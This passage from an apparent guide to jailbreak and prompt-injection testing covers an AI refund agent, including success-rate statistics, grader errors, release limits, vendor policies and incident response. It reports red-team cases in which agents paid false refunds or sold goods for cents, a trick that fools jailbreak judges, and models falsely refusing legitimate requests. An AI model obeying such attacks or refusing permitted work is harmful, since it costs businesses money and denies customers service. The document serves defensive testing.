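If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The retailer can limit the number of attempts by locking an account after five suspicious requests. That would cut the chance to about 2.5% per account, though an attacker could open more accounts.

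The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance, which is often untrue. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 system card, from November 2025, Gray Swan measured success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, using attacks that had already worked on several models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the results:

| Attempts | Measured success | Success if every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance |
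|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

At 100 attempts, the measured rate is far below the one the formula gives, probably because some test cases were much harder than others. If attacks succeeded on 7.5% of attempts in 63% of the cases and never in the rest, the success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts would be 4.7%, 34% and 63%, almost exactly what Gray Swan found. Other mixtures could also fit, but if this one is roughly right, another hundred attempts of the same kind would barely raise the rate. However, 63% is not an upper limit, because Anthropic warned that determined attackers with time to work on specific weaknesses would probably do better.

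Few developers publish results over several attempts. VentureBeat compared documents available in spring 2026 and found that Anthropic reported such results for prompt injection, while OpenAI, Google and Meta did not.

Anthropic has since replaced that benchmark because its newer models resisted nearly all the attacks. The July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 gives results on the new benchmark after 1, 10 and 15 attempts. The attack success rate rose from 0.2% after one attempt to 2.0% after 15 for Opus 5, and from 3.1% to 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures could help the retailer choose a model, but they don't measure how often its own agent would pay a false refund.

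### What zero successes show

A test with no successes still puts an upper bound on the jailbreak's true success rate. If that rate is p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of roughly 3/n, known as the rule of three. For 300 attempts, the bound is about 1%. If the true rate were higher than that, all 300 attempts would fail less than 5% of the time.

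| Attempts without a success | Upper bound on the rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 200 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | Almost 100% |
| 300 | 1% | 87% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 18% |

The retailer would need to run about 5,700 attempts without a success to be confident that an attacker with 200 attempts had less than a 10% chance of succeeding.

Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which people emailed an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 and tried to make it reveal a secret. Nobody succeeded in 6,000 attempts. The rule of three would put the upper bound on the success rate at 0.05% if the attempts were independent, but they were not, since everyone attacked the same agent and many people probably tried similar tricks.

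A result of zero successful attacks also applies only to the kind of task tested. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface instead, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time.

A headline can overstate a result of zero successful attacks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* refers to a test in which no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, the rule of three would still allow attacks to succeed in up to about 2.3% of similar ones. The result also depended on Anthropic's strongest product safeguards. Without them, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 11 scenarios with extended thinking on and 15 with it off. A retailer that builds its own agent on the model can't assume the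 agent has the same safeguards.

### Why rewordings count for less

Three hundred rewordings of one attack don't count as 300 independent attempts, because they may all fail for the same reason if the agent recognises the underlying trick. The retailer would then learn that its agent probably resists that attack, but almost nothing about whether it resists other attacks.

An approximate correction is the effective sample size, the number of independent attempts that would provide as much information:

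n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of attempts and m is the number of rewordings of each attack. The correlation ρ (rho) is 0 if the results of different rewordings are unrelated and 1 if the rewordings always succeed or fail together.

| Test | Effective attempts if ρ = 0.1 | Effective attempts if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 different attacks, one wording each | 300 | 300 |
| 60 attacks, five wordings each | 214 | 100 |
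| One attack, 300 wordings | 10 | 2 |

Rewordings still have some value. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that a single success rate for an attack is incomplete without results for its variants. The retailer should therefore test many attacks, each in a few wordings, and record the success rate of the most successful wording as well as the average.

Repeating the same request can also reveal a fault, because models choose their words partly at random. For *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an old open-weight model, without a jailbreak. None succeeded in the basic test. When the researchers asked for 100 answers to each request, a language-model grader counted half of the requests as successful. Newer models may behave differently, but one refusal is weak evidence that the model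 will refuse the same request again.

### Comparing two model versions

Before switching models, the retailer will want to know whether the new version is safer, but small tests are unreliable for this. If both versions had a true success rate of 3.5% and staff made 100 attempts on each, the number of successful jailbreaks would differ by three or more about a third of the time.

The number of attempts needed on each version is approximately:

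n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from choosing a significance level of 5%, which means a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and a power of 80%, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For rates of 5% and 2%, the formula gives 585 and a slightly more exact version gives 588, so the retailer needs about 590 attempts on each.

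| Rates to tell apart | Attempts on each version |
|---|---|
| 40% and 5% | About 20 |
| 10% and 5% | About 435 |
| 5% and 2% | About 590 |
| 1% and 0.5% | About 4,700 |
| 5% and 4% | About 6,700 |

A short weekly test can therefore catch an old jailbreak that has started working well again, but not a slight weakening of the model's defences. Large improvements are also easy to confirm. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that one technique succeeded over 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran the evaluation itself and had used attacks from its own red-teaming to strengthen the newer model, so the result doesn't show how Sol would handle an unfamiliar technique.

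The retailer should run the same tests on both versions instead of comparing a new result with an old report. In its May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic said the model refused 95.08% of malicious coding requests. The July card gives 89.42% for the same model, and Anthropic attributes the difference to updates to the evaluation.

### When the grader is wrong

When a language model grades the answers, its mistakes change the reported success rate. Suppose 20 of 1,000 attacks really succeed:

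| Grader | Real successes counted | Failures wrongly counted as successes | Reported rate | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 20 | 0 | 2.0% | 100% |
| Catches 90% of successes, wrongly flags 3% of failures | 18 | 29 | 4.7% | 96.9% |
| Catches 50% of successes, wrongly flags 0.1% of failures | 10 | 1 | 1.1% | 98.9% |
| Marks every answer safe | 0 | 0 | 0% | 98.0% |

A grader that marks everything safe is 98% accurate and useless. The retailer therefore needs two figures for its grader: the share of real successes it catches (c) and the share of failures it wrongly flags (f). Chouldechova and colleagues give the relationship:

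Reported rate = c × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging it gives:

True rate = (reported rate − f) / (c − f)

For the grader that reports 4.7%, the estimated true rate is (4.7 − 3) / (90 − 3), or about 2%. When successes are rare, a small error in f can change this estimate substantially. If f were really 4%, the same 4.7% would imply a true rate of only 0.8%.

The grader's error rates can also differ between models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and the grader is 80% accurate on each. The measured rates are still 60% and 46%, which looks like a difference in safety.

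Errors in scoring answers can greatly distort the measured success rate. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate a request into a language with little available text. Counting every answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success gave a success rate of 96.0%, while scoring by a language model with detailed instructions gave 2.7%. For one of the models tested, 31 of 50 answers only translated the request back into English.

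Graders can also miss harmful answers. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared automated verdicts with human labels on 596 answers, then tried to mislead the graders. Adding a refusal sentence to the start of a harmful answer changed the verdicts of general language models 39% to 88% of the time. Some graders may refuse to process harmful text. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) graded with an uncensored model to reduce this problem.

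People should therefore read every answer that the grader flags and a random sample of the rest. With the grader that reports 4.7%, staff would read 47 flagged answers and find 18 real successes. If they then checked 300 of the other 953 and found none, there could still be about nine missed successes by the rule of three, so the true rate could be as high as 2.7%.

### Testing harmless requests too

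An agent that refuses every request would pass any jailbreak test. Each set of attacks therefore needs a set of harmless requests that look similar. If an attack uses a long, emotional story to support a false claim, the matching harmless request should use a similar story to support a genuine one. The harmless set should also include messages from customers writing in other languages and orders with unusual delivery notes.

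Anthropic tests its coding agent with 61 malicious requests and 61 legitimate ones, running each ten times. In the July results, Claude Sonnet 5 refused more of the malicious requests than Opus 5 (92.37% against 89.00%) but completed fewer of the legitimate ones (91.55% against 99.82%). In the June card for Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported a similar trade-off with that model's predecessor, which refused fewer malicious requests but also fewer legitimate ones.

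Some developers will accept a little more risk to reduce false refusals. In a coding test, 2.09% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 with its safeguards on and extended thinking enabled, compared with 0.43% for Opus 4.7. Anthropic still considered the newer version a better balance between robustness and false positives. The retailer might disagree, so it should set its own limits for successful attacks and false refusals. If the agent handles 200 genuine refund requests a day, a false-refusal rate of 2% means it wrongly refuses four of them.

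### Rules for release

The retailer should write down its limits and the number of attempts before testing. The illustrative limits below assume 300 different attacks, each attempted once, and 300 matching harmless requests.

| Result | Release | Release with restrictions | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden tool requests that succeed, or leaks of customer data | 0 | Not allowed | 1 or more |
| Wrongful refunds in 300 attacks | 0 or 1 | 2 to 8 | 9 or more |
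| Successes when staff repeat the best attack 50 times | 0 to 2 | 3 to 12 | 13 or more |
| Harmless requests refused, out of 300 | 0 to 6 | 7 to 15 | 16 or more |

The worst result determines the outcome. The restriction for wrongful refunds could be that staff must approve every payment. For false refusals, the agent could pass any customer it refuses to a member of staff. A result that depends on an unchecked grader doesn't count as a pass.

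The refund limits correspond to 95% upper bounds of 2% and 5% on the attack success rate. If dishonest customers made 20 attempts a day and each success cost $50, those rates would cost about $7,300 and $18,250 a year. A published jailbreak could lead to far more attempts and a higher success rate, so the best attack needs its own limit.

With 300 attacks, a version with a true wrongful-refund rate of 1% would meet the limit for unrestricted release only about 20% of the time. With 1,000 attacks, the retailer could allow up to 12 successful attacks and keep the same 2% bound, and that version would pass about 79% of the time. Staff shouldn't retest a failed version until it passes. A version with a true rate of 2% has less than a 2% chance of passing a single 300-attack test, but about a 15% chance of passing at least once in ten tries.

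For customer data, zero leaks in 300 attempts is too weak a guarantee by itself. The retailer should rely mainly on the permission checks inside its tools, and treat even one leak as evidence that a check is missing or broken.

### What a pass can't show

The upper bounds apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. An attacker who studies the agent's answers and adapts may do much better. In 2026, Anthropic tested its latest models with Gray Swan's automated attacker, which initially found no successful attacks. The two companies then trained a stronger version against older models. It succeeded in 7.03% of attempts on Opus 4.8 without extra safeguards, and at least once in 23 of 40 scenarios, so the initial result was partly due to a weak attacker.

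OpenAI had a similar problem with existing tests. Its *GPT-Red* (2026) says the company's latest models scored too well on the commonly used tests for the results to reveal much. In response, OpenAI trained an automated attacker, also called GPT-Red, which it also used to attack an agent running a vending machine in an OpenAI office. TechRepublic reports that GPT-Red got the agent to offer an item worth more than $100 for 50 cents and cancel another customer's order, which is close to what the retailer fears.

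Adaptive tests can also overstate the danger. Anthropic notes that its automated attacker practises on the test scenarios and gets many attempts at each, whereas real attackers usually don't know how a product works and risk detection each time they try. Testers can also measure resistance by how long an attack takes to succeed, though Davies, who used this measure to compare models, calls it rough. The retailer could ask its outside firm to record how long it took to get the first wrongful refund.

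No number of attempts can put an upper bound on the success rate of a technique that nobody has found yet. An agent that withstands 5,700 attacks could fail the next day against a new one that works every time. The retailer should therefore keep its refund limits even after a perfect result.

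## What to prepare, and what to do when a jailbreak or its fix arrives

The retailer should decide in advance who will do what when a new jailbreak appears. Much of the preparation concerns its suppliers, whose update policies determine which fixes reach the retailer automatically, which it must install, and how long its model will stay available.

### Pinned versions and automatic updates

Pinning a version lets the retailer test new weights before its customers use them, but it also delays any fix in those weights until the retailer switches, which took 21 days in its timeline. Automatic updates deliver the fix sooner but can introduce a fault that nobody has tested for.

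Microsoft lets customers of its Azure cloud service choose, for each deployment, whether to stay on one model version until they change it themselves, move when a newer version becomes the default, or move when their current version retires. For OpenAI's models, Microsoft promises at least two weeks' notice of a new default. It also keeps the previous major version available until its retirement date, so a customer can switch back if the new one causes trouble. A customer that opts out of automatic updates and overlooks the retirement date loses the service that day.

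The retailer should pin its version because its agent can spend money, and it should set a deadline for testing each update. If it had switched and confirmed the fix within ten days of the model update in its timeline, the gap would have been 87 days instead of 101. An organisation with nobody to test new versions is probably safer with automatic updates.

A pinned model's behaviour can still change. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the weights behind a model ID never change, but the safety classifiers and other software around them can, which occasionally alters the model's behaviour slightly. A classifier fix can therefore reach a pinned Claude model without any work by the customer. Fable 5 got new classifiers this way in time for its return on 1 July 2026, and again on 7 August.

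Unwanted changes can arrive the same way, and customers may not notice them. Fable 5 originally restricted some requests about developing advanced language models without notifying the user. Fortune reports that Anthropic expected these restrictions to affect about 0.03% of traffic and later made them visible. The retailer's customers would hardly ever trigger them, but its weekly tests are the only dependable way to notice a hidden restriction that does affect its customers.

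The retailer should also ask what happens to safeguards as a model ages. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* uses "legacy" for a model that still works but will receive no more updates. It doesn't specify whether those updates include changes to the classifiers.

### How long a version lasts

How much notice customers get before a model is withdrawn depends on the supplier. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells models from many developers through its Bedrock service. AWS's *Model lifecycle* sets the terms for models launched on Bedrock since 7 September 2026. DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud company, is another supplier.

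| Supplier | Notice before retirement | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least six months for generally available models, three for specialised ones; previews may get only two weeks | Shorter if safety or compliance requires it |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | Requests fail after the retirement date |
| AWS, on Bedrock | Six months or 45 days, depending on the model | No automatic move to a newer model |
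| DigitalOcean | 14 days | May follow the developer's schedule for OpenAI and Anthropic models |

Notice can be shorter than these general terms suggest. OpenAI gave six months' notice before shutting down GPT-5, but on 14 October 2026 it announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down in three months.

A reseller's dates may also differ from the developer's. A Microsoft schedule listed GPT-4.1 for retirement on 14 October 2026, three months before OpenAI's date. AWS keeps Bedrock models launched under its earlier policy, *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, available for at least 12 months. The retailer should put its supplier's date in a calendar or have a program check it. OpenAI's interface can return a shutdown date for each model.

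These policies cover retirement but not whether resellers receive classifier fixes later than the developer's own customers. Fable 5's return provides only partial evidence. Anthropic gave no date for the cloud services, but Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found the model working on Bedrock on 1 July, the day it returned to Anthropic's platform, so any extra wait there was short. The test confirmed that the model was available, but not that the new classifier blocked Amazon's technique.

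The product name may not show who runs the service. On AWS, Anthropic operates one of its services, while Amazon operates Bedrock. Google Cloud also has one version managed by Anthropic and one managed by Google. The retailer should find out who runs the version it is buying, so that it knows whom to ask about a missing fix.

### Terms to ask for

The retailer should ask for five terms before signing a contract. Published policies offer only some of them.

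| Term | What suppliers offer publicly |
|---|---|
| Notice of retirement | Between 14 days and six months in most cases |
| Notice of classifier changes | No promise in the lifecycle policies of OpenAI, Anthropic or AWS |
| A named contact for jailbreaks | General support and reporting channels |
| Repair targets by severity | Anthropic promises immediate preliminary work on the most severe class, without a date for finishing |
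| Permission to test | Anthropic accepts reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 through the reporting platform HackerOne; refund tests need separate permission |

The retailer should base repair targets on its own damage rating, since a refund jailbreak would score zero on the developers' cyber scales. For a jailbreak that exposes customer data, the retailer might ask for a reply within four hours and an interim fix within three days. For one that produces small refunds, a reply within two working days and an interim fix within three weeks might be enough. No supplier can guarantee a repair, so the contract should also give the retailer a remedy if the supplier misses a target, such as the right to leave early.

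A small retailer may get none of this beyond what the standard terms include. It should at least find out how to get an answer within a working day on whether a fix is active for its model on the service it uses.

A retailer that uses GPT-5 should also make sure that OpenAI's warnings go to the person on call, not to whoever opened the account. If the retailer's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI sends a warning email and, usually after seven days of further such requests, cuts off the whole organisation. Attaching an identifier to each shopper lets OpenAI block one person instead, but OpenAI can't currently reverse such a block, so a shopper blocked by mistake will need another way to ask for a refund.

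### A second model

The suspension of Fable 5 showed that a model can become unavailable overnight. Buying it from two cloud companies wouldn't have helped. InfoCom's *Οι ΗΠΑ άρουν τους περιορισμούς στα μοντέλα Fable 5 και Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, who says the same of any government decision aimed at the developer. The substitute should therefore come from a different developer.

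A business can't safely choose a substitute model on the day its usual one is suspended. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises affected companies to find every program that calls the suspended model, including through aliases, routing rules and automatic fallbacks. Before sending work to a substitute, companies should check their promises to customers, their rules on handling data and any requirement to validate a new model. The retailer can do all of this in advance.

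It also has to test whether its software works with the substitute. A replacement may leave out a field or call tools in a different order without raising error rates, according to baeke.info (2026), which summarises Microsoft's guidance. If the missing field were the order number, the refund tool would reject the request and the customer might only hear that something had gone wrong. Some incompatibilities are easier to spot because the model returns an error. Recent Claude models do this if a program changes the "temperature" setting, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Older models accepted such changes.

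A substitute model may become unavailable if it isn't used. Once a Bedrock model enters its notice period, AWS may withdraw it from customers who haven't used it for 15 days. The retailer could send 2% of conversations, or about four of its 200 daily refund requests, to its second model, which would keep the connection active and reveal obvious faults. Some models also require permissions before use. Fable 5 on Bedrock, for example, requires customers to agree to share data with Anthropic, which the retailer's privacy staff should consider before an emergency.

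The retailer should keep its prompts and tests on its own systems too. OpenAI gave customers until 30 November 2026 before shutting down its tools for storing reusable prompts and running evaluations. A regression set kept only in a tool like that could be lost along with the model.

Maintaining a second model roughly doubles the testing, so the retailer could reasonably use a web form instead and have staff handle all 200 refunds. A second model is much easier to justify for an organisation that can't replace its main model with people for three weeks.

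### A switch for each tool

The retailer needs to be able to restrict one tool without stopping the others.

| Tool | Emergency setting | What customers can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Off | See their orders on the website |
| Issue a refund | Staff approve every payment | Get a refund after a person checks it |
| Open a tracking page | Off | Follow a link to the courier's site |
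| Send an email | Off | Get messages from the ordinary order system |

Each switch has to work inside the tool's own software, as the permanent limits do. At least two people should be able to use the switches without asking permission, and one of them should be on call at weekends. Every three months, a tester should turn on each switch in the copy of the system, send the tool a direct request and confirm that it refuses.

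The approval step can also fail. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* advises customers whose agents take sensitive security actions to "fail closed", or refuse the action, when review is unavailable. The same rule suits refunds, so payments should wait if the approval queue breaks down.

### The first hours

When a new jailbreak appears, the head of security first decides whether it could matter to the retailer. It could matter only if an attacker can get the necessary input to the agent and the agent has data or a tool worth attacking. For example, a technique that depends on uploading images is irrelevant to an agent that accepts only text.

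A tester then uses the jailbreak to try to get a false refund from the copy of the live system. Repeating a published request for malware could disable the live agent, because OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access to its most cyber-capable models from an entire organisation after suspicious cyber activity. Access returns after seven days, and a customer that can't wait that long has to appeal to support. The tester should therefore use the separate test account and tell the supplier's contact that the test is under way.

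The retailer should restrict a tool before testing the technique if it could not undo the damage. If the technique might expose customers' records, staff should switch off the relevant tool at once, because nobody can take leaked data back. On the figures invented for this example, a data leak after publication has an expected cost of $5,000 a day (1% of $500,000). For small refunds, the retailer can usually wait a few hours for the test result, because it holds them for a day before paying.

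If none of 50 attempts works, the success rate could still be as high as about 6%. Staff can leave the tools on, but they should try several rewordings of the jailbreak over the next two days.

Shutting down the whole agent may be right if nobody can tell which tool is exposed, but it creates a lot of extra work for staff. Suppose the agent also answers 600 order questions a day that would take staff two minutes each. A full shutdown would add 20 hours of work a day for those questions, on top of ten hours for refunds, even though the questions had nothing to do with the jailbreak. Attackers would also learn that a frightening post is enough to take the retailer's service offline.

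### The next few days

The retailer now has to find out whether anyone has already used the technique. Searching the logs for the published wording will miss attackers who changed it, so staff should also look for other signs of its use, such as refunds with no matching delivery problem, a run of refused tool calls followed by a successful one, or the same unusual story from several accounts.

The search should go back as far as the logs do, because someone may have discovered the jailbreak long before it was published. If the retailer kept logs for only 30 days, a search run on the day the jailbreak was published would miss the first five days of the gap. Keeping tool and refund logs for six months would cover all 101 days, though the retailer would need to justify storing personal data for that long.

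Staff should preserve the relevant logs before changing anything. The report to the cloud company and the developer should contain:

- the full test conversation and any planted document
- the exact model ID, the cloud service and region, and the times of the requests
- the number of attempts and successes
- the harm to the retailer, and whether real attackers have caused it
- whether the technique is already public

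The retailer should send working jailbreaks to the supplier through a secure channel. It should remove customers' personal details from any real conversations it shares, unless the supplier needs them and the contract allows it.

Customer service needs to know why refunds are slower, and finance needs to stop any false payments that haven't gone out yet. The retailer's contracts may also require it to notify its insurer or payment provider. The retailer should directly tell customers whose accounts the attackers took over. In a public statement, it can describe the effect on customers without explaining the technique, because details of an unfixed jailbreak would mostly help other attackers.

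### What the law requires of deployers

Existing data-breach law covers breaches caused by jailbreaks. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation responsible for personal data must report a breach to its data-protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the organisation must also tell the people affected without undue delay. It must keep a record of every breach, including those it doesn't report.

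If the agent shows one customer's address to another, the retailer has a personal data breach. False refunds alone are a financial loss and don't trigger the duty to report a breach. The EU's 72-hour reporting deadline includes weekends and keeps running while the developer investigates, so the retailer may have to send a first report with details missing and add them later. Countries outside the EU have their own deadlines, and the retailer's lawyer should list the relevant ones beforehand.

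The EU AI Act currently adds little for a refund agent. Its main duties for deployers concern high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people for loans, so they probably don't apply to the retailer. Deployers of high-risk systems will have to monitor them, suspend use if they present a serious risk, report serious incidents and keep logs for at least six months. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The recruiter who uses a model to score CVs should prepare for them.

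The retailer may still have a duty under the Act, because a company that builds an agent on somebody else's model and runs it under its own name may count as a provider as well as a deployer. Since August 2026, providers of systems that talk directly to people have had to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. The retailer can meet this duty with a fixed notice in the chat window, which a jailbreak can't remove.

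### Until the fix arrives

Every emergency restriction should have an owner, a reason and an expiry date. On that date the owner has to renew, change or remove the restriction. Without a date, people tend to leave a restriction in place because nobody wants responsibility for lifting it.

Such restrictions can eventually cost more than they save. If staff approve all 200 refunds, the retailer pays $200 a day for eight more hours of work than usual. That is easily justified for the first week, when the retailer doesn't know how many people are using the jailbreak. If the logs then show only a few attempts, it can find a cheaper limit. Lowering the approval threshold from $50 to $20 might send 100 refunds a day to staff, which would cost $75 a day more than usual.

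At each review, the owner should check new attempts in the logs, the amount lost, complaints from honest customers and the supplier's progress. If attacks are increasing, the owner should tighten the limit, even if the supplier has promised a fix for next week.

### When a supplier announces a fix

An announcement can be true and still not apply to the retailer. The developer may have fixed only its own platform, or only a newer model, or only the original wording. The retailer should ask four questions:

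1. Is the fix a classifier change or new weights?
2. Is it active now for our model ID, cloud service and region?
3. Did you test reworded versions of the attack?
4. Which legitimate requests does it block more often?

The retailer then repeats the attack through its usual cloud service, making the same number of attempts as before and trying several rewordings. It also runs the regression set, the private tests and the matching harmless requests, and applies the limits it set in advance. If the supplier sends blocked requests to another model, as Anthropic does with Fable 5, staff should check that the attack doesn't work on that model.

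New weights can go live in stages, perhaps with one conversation in ten on the first day. This helps find broken formats and tools, but it won't reveal a small rise in false refusals. A tenth of the traffic contains only 20 genuine refund requests a day. If the false-refusal rate rose from 2% to 6%, the retailer would see about one false refusal a day instead of one every two or three days, and could easily mistake the difference for chance. The retailer therefore needs the harmless test set to detect a change of that size.

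A classifier change usually has no such stages, because the supplier applies it to everyone on the service. If new weights cause trouble, the retailer can go back to an older pinned version, but it can't reverse a classifier change. If a classifier starts blocking honest customers, the quickest remedy is to pass them to staff while the supplier investigates.

Staff should count refusals separately from errors. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* explains that when a classifier blocks a request on Bedrock, the customer's software receives a successful response labelled as a refusal. A dashboard that counts only failed requests would show no problem while the agent refused users' requests. AWS warns that this model refuses materially more often than earlier Claude models and tells customers to design their software with this in mind.

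Once the tests pass and refusals look normal, the retailer lifts the restrictions one at a time. It adds the attack to its regression set and records when the fix reached its system and when its own test confirmed that the fix worked.

### The retailer's response, day by day

The retailer in the earlier timeline learned of the jailbreak on 6 April, when the researcher published it. Its response could have gone like this:

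| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 6 April, morning | The head of security reads the publication and decides that the technique could work in the chat window |
| 6 April, afternoon | On the copy, 17 of 50 attempts produce a false refund; staff start approving every refund |
| 7 April | A log search finds eight false refunds, worth $340 in total, on three accounts since 30 March, but no leaked data; the retailer reports to the cloud company and the developer |
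| 8 April | The developer replies that it has blocked the technique since 20 March; the retailer tests again through its cloud company, and 16 of 50 attempts succeed |
| 13 April | At the first review, the retailer lowers the approval threshold to $20 and caps automatic refunds at $1,500 a day, in place of approving everything |
| 27 April and 11 May | The cloud company still doesn't have the classifier, so the retailer renews both limits |
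| 18 May | The developer releases the model update |
| 22 May | The update resists the attack but refuses 18 of 300 harmless requests, so the retailer doesn't release it |
| 3 June | With rewritten instructions and 300 new harmless requests, it refuses five |
| 4 June | One conversation in ten moves to the update |
| 8 June | All conversations move |
| 11 June | One of 50 attempts succeeds through the live service, which is within the limit; the retailer records the fix as confirmed |
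| 12 June | The normal refund limits return |

The restrictions cost about $5,900 in extra staff time ($1,400 for the first week and $4,500 for the next 60 days). Approving every refund until 12 June would have cost $13,400. The expected loss from doing nothing after publication was $6,600, only slightly more than the retailer spent, but that average includes many jailbreaks that nobody uses. This one was public, worked a third of the time and had already cost the retailer money, so the loss could have been far higher.

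If the retailer had relied on the developer's reply of 8 April, it would have lifted its restrictions two months too early, because the reply was accurate only for the developer's own platform. If the retailer had already set up and tested an account on that platform, it could have moved its agent there in April instead of waiting. Confirming the fix on 13 April would then have ended the gap after 42 days.
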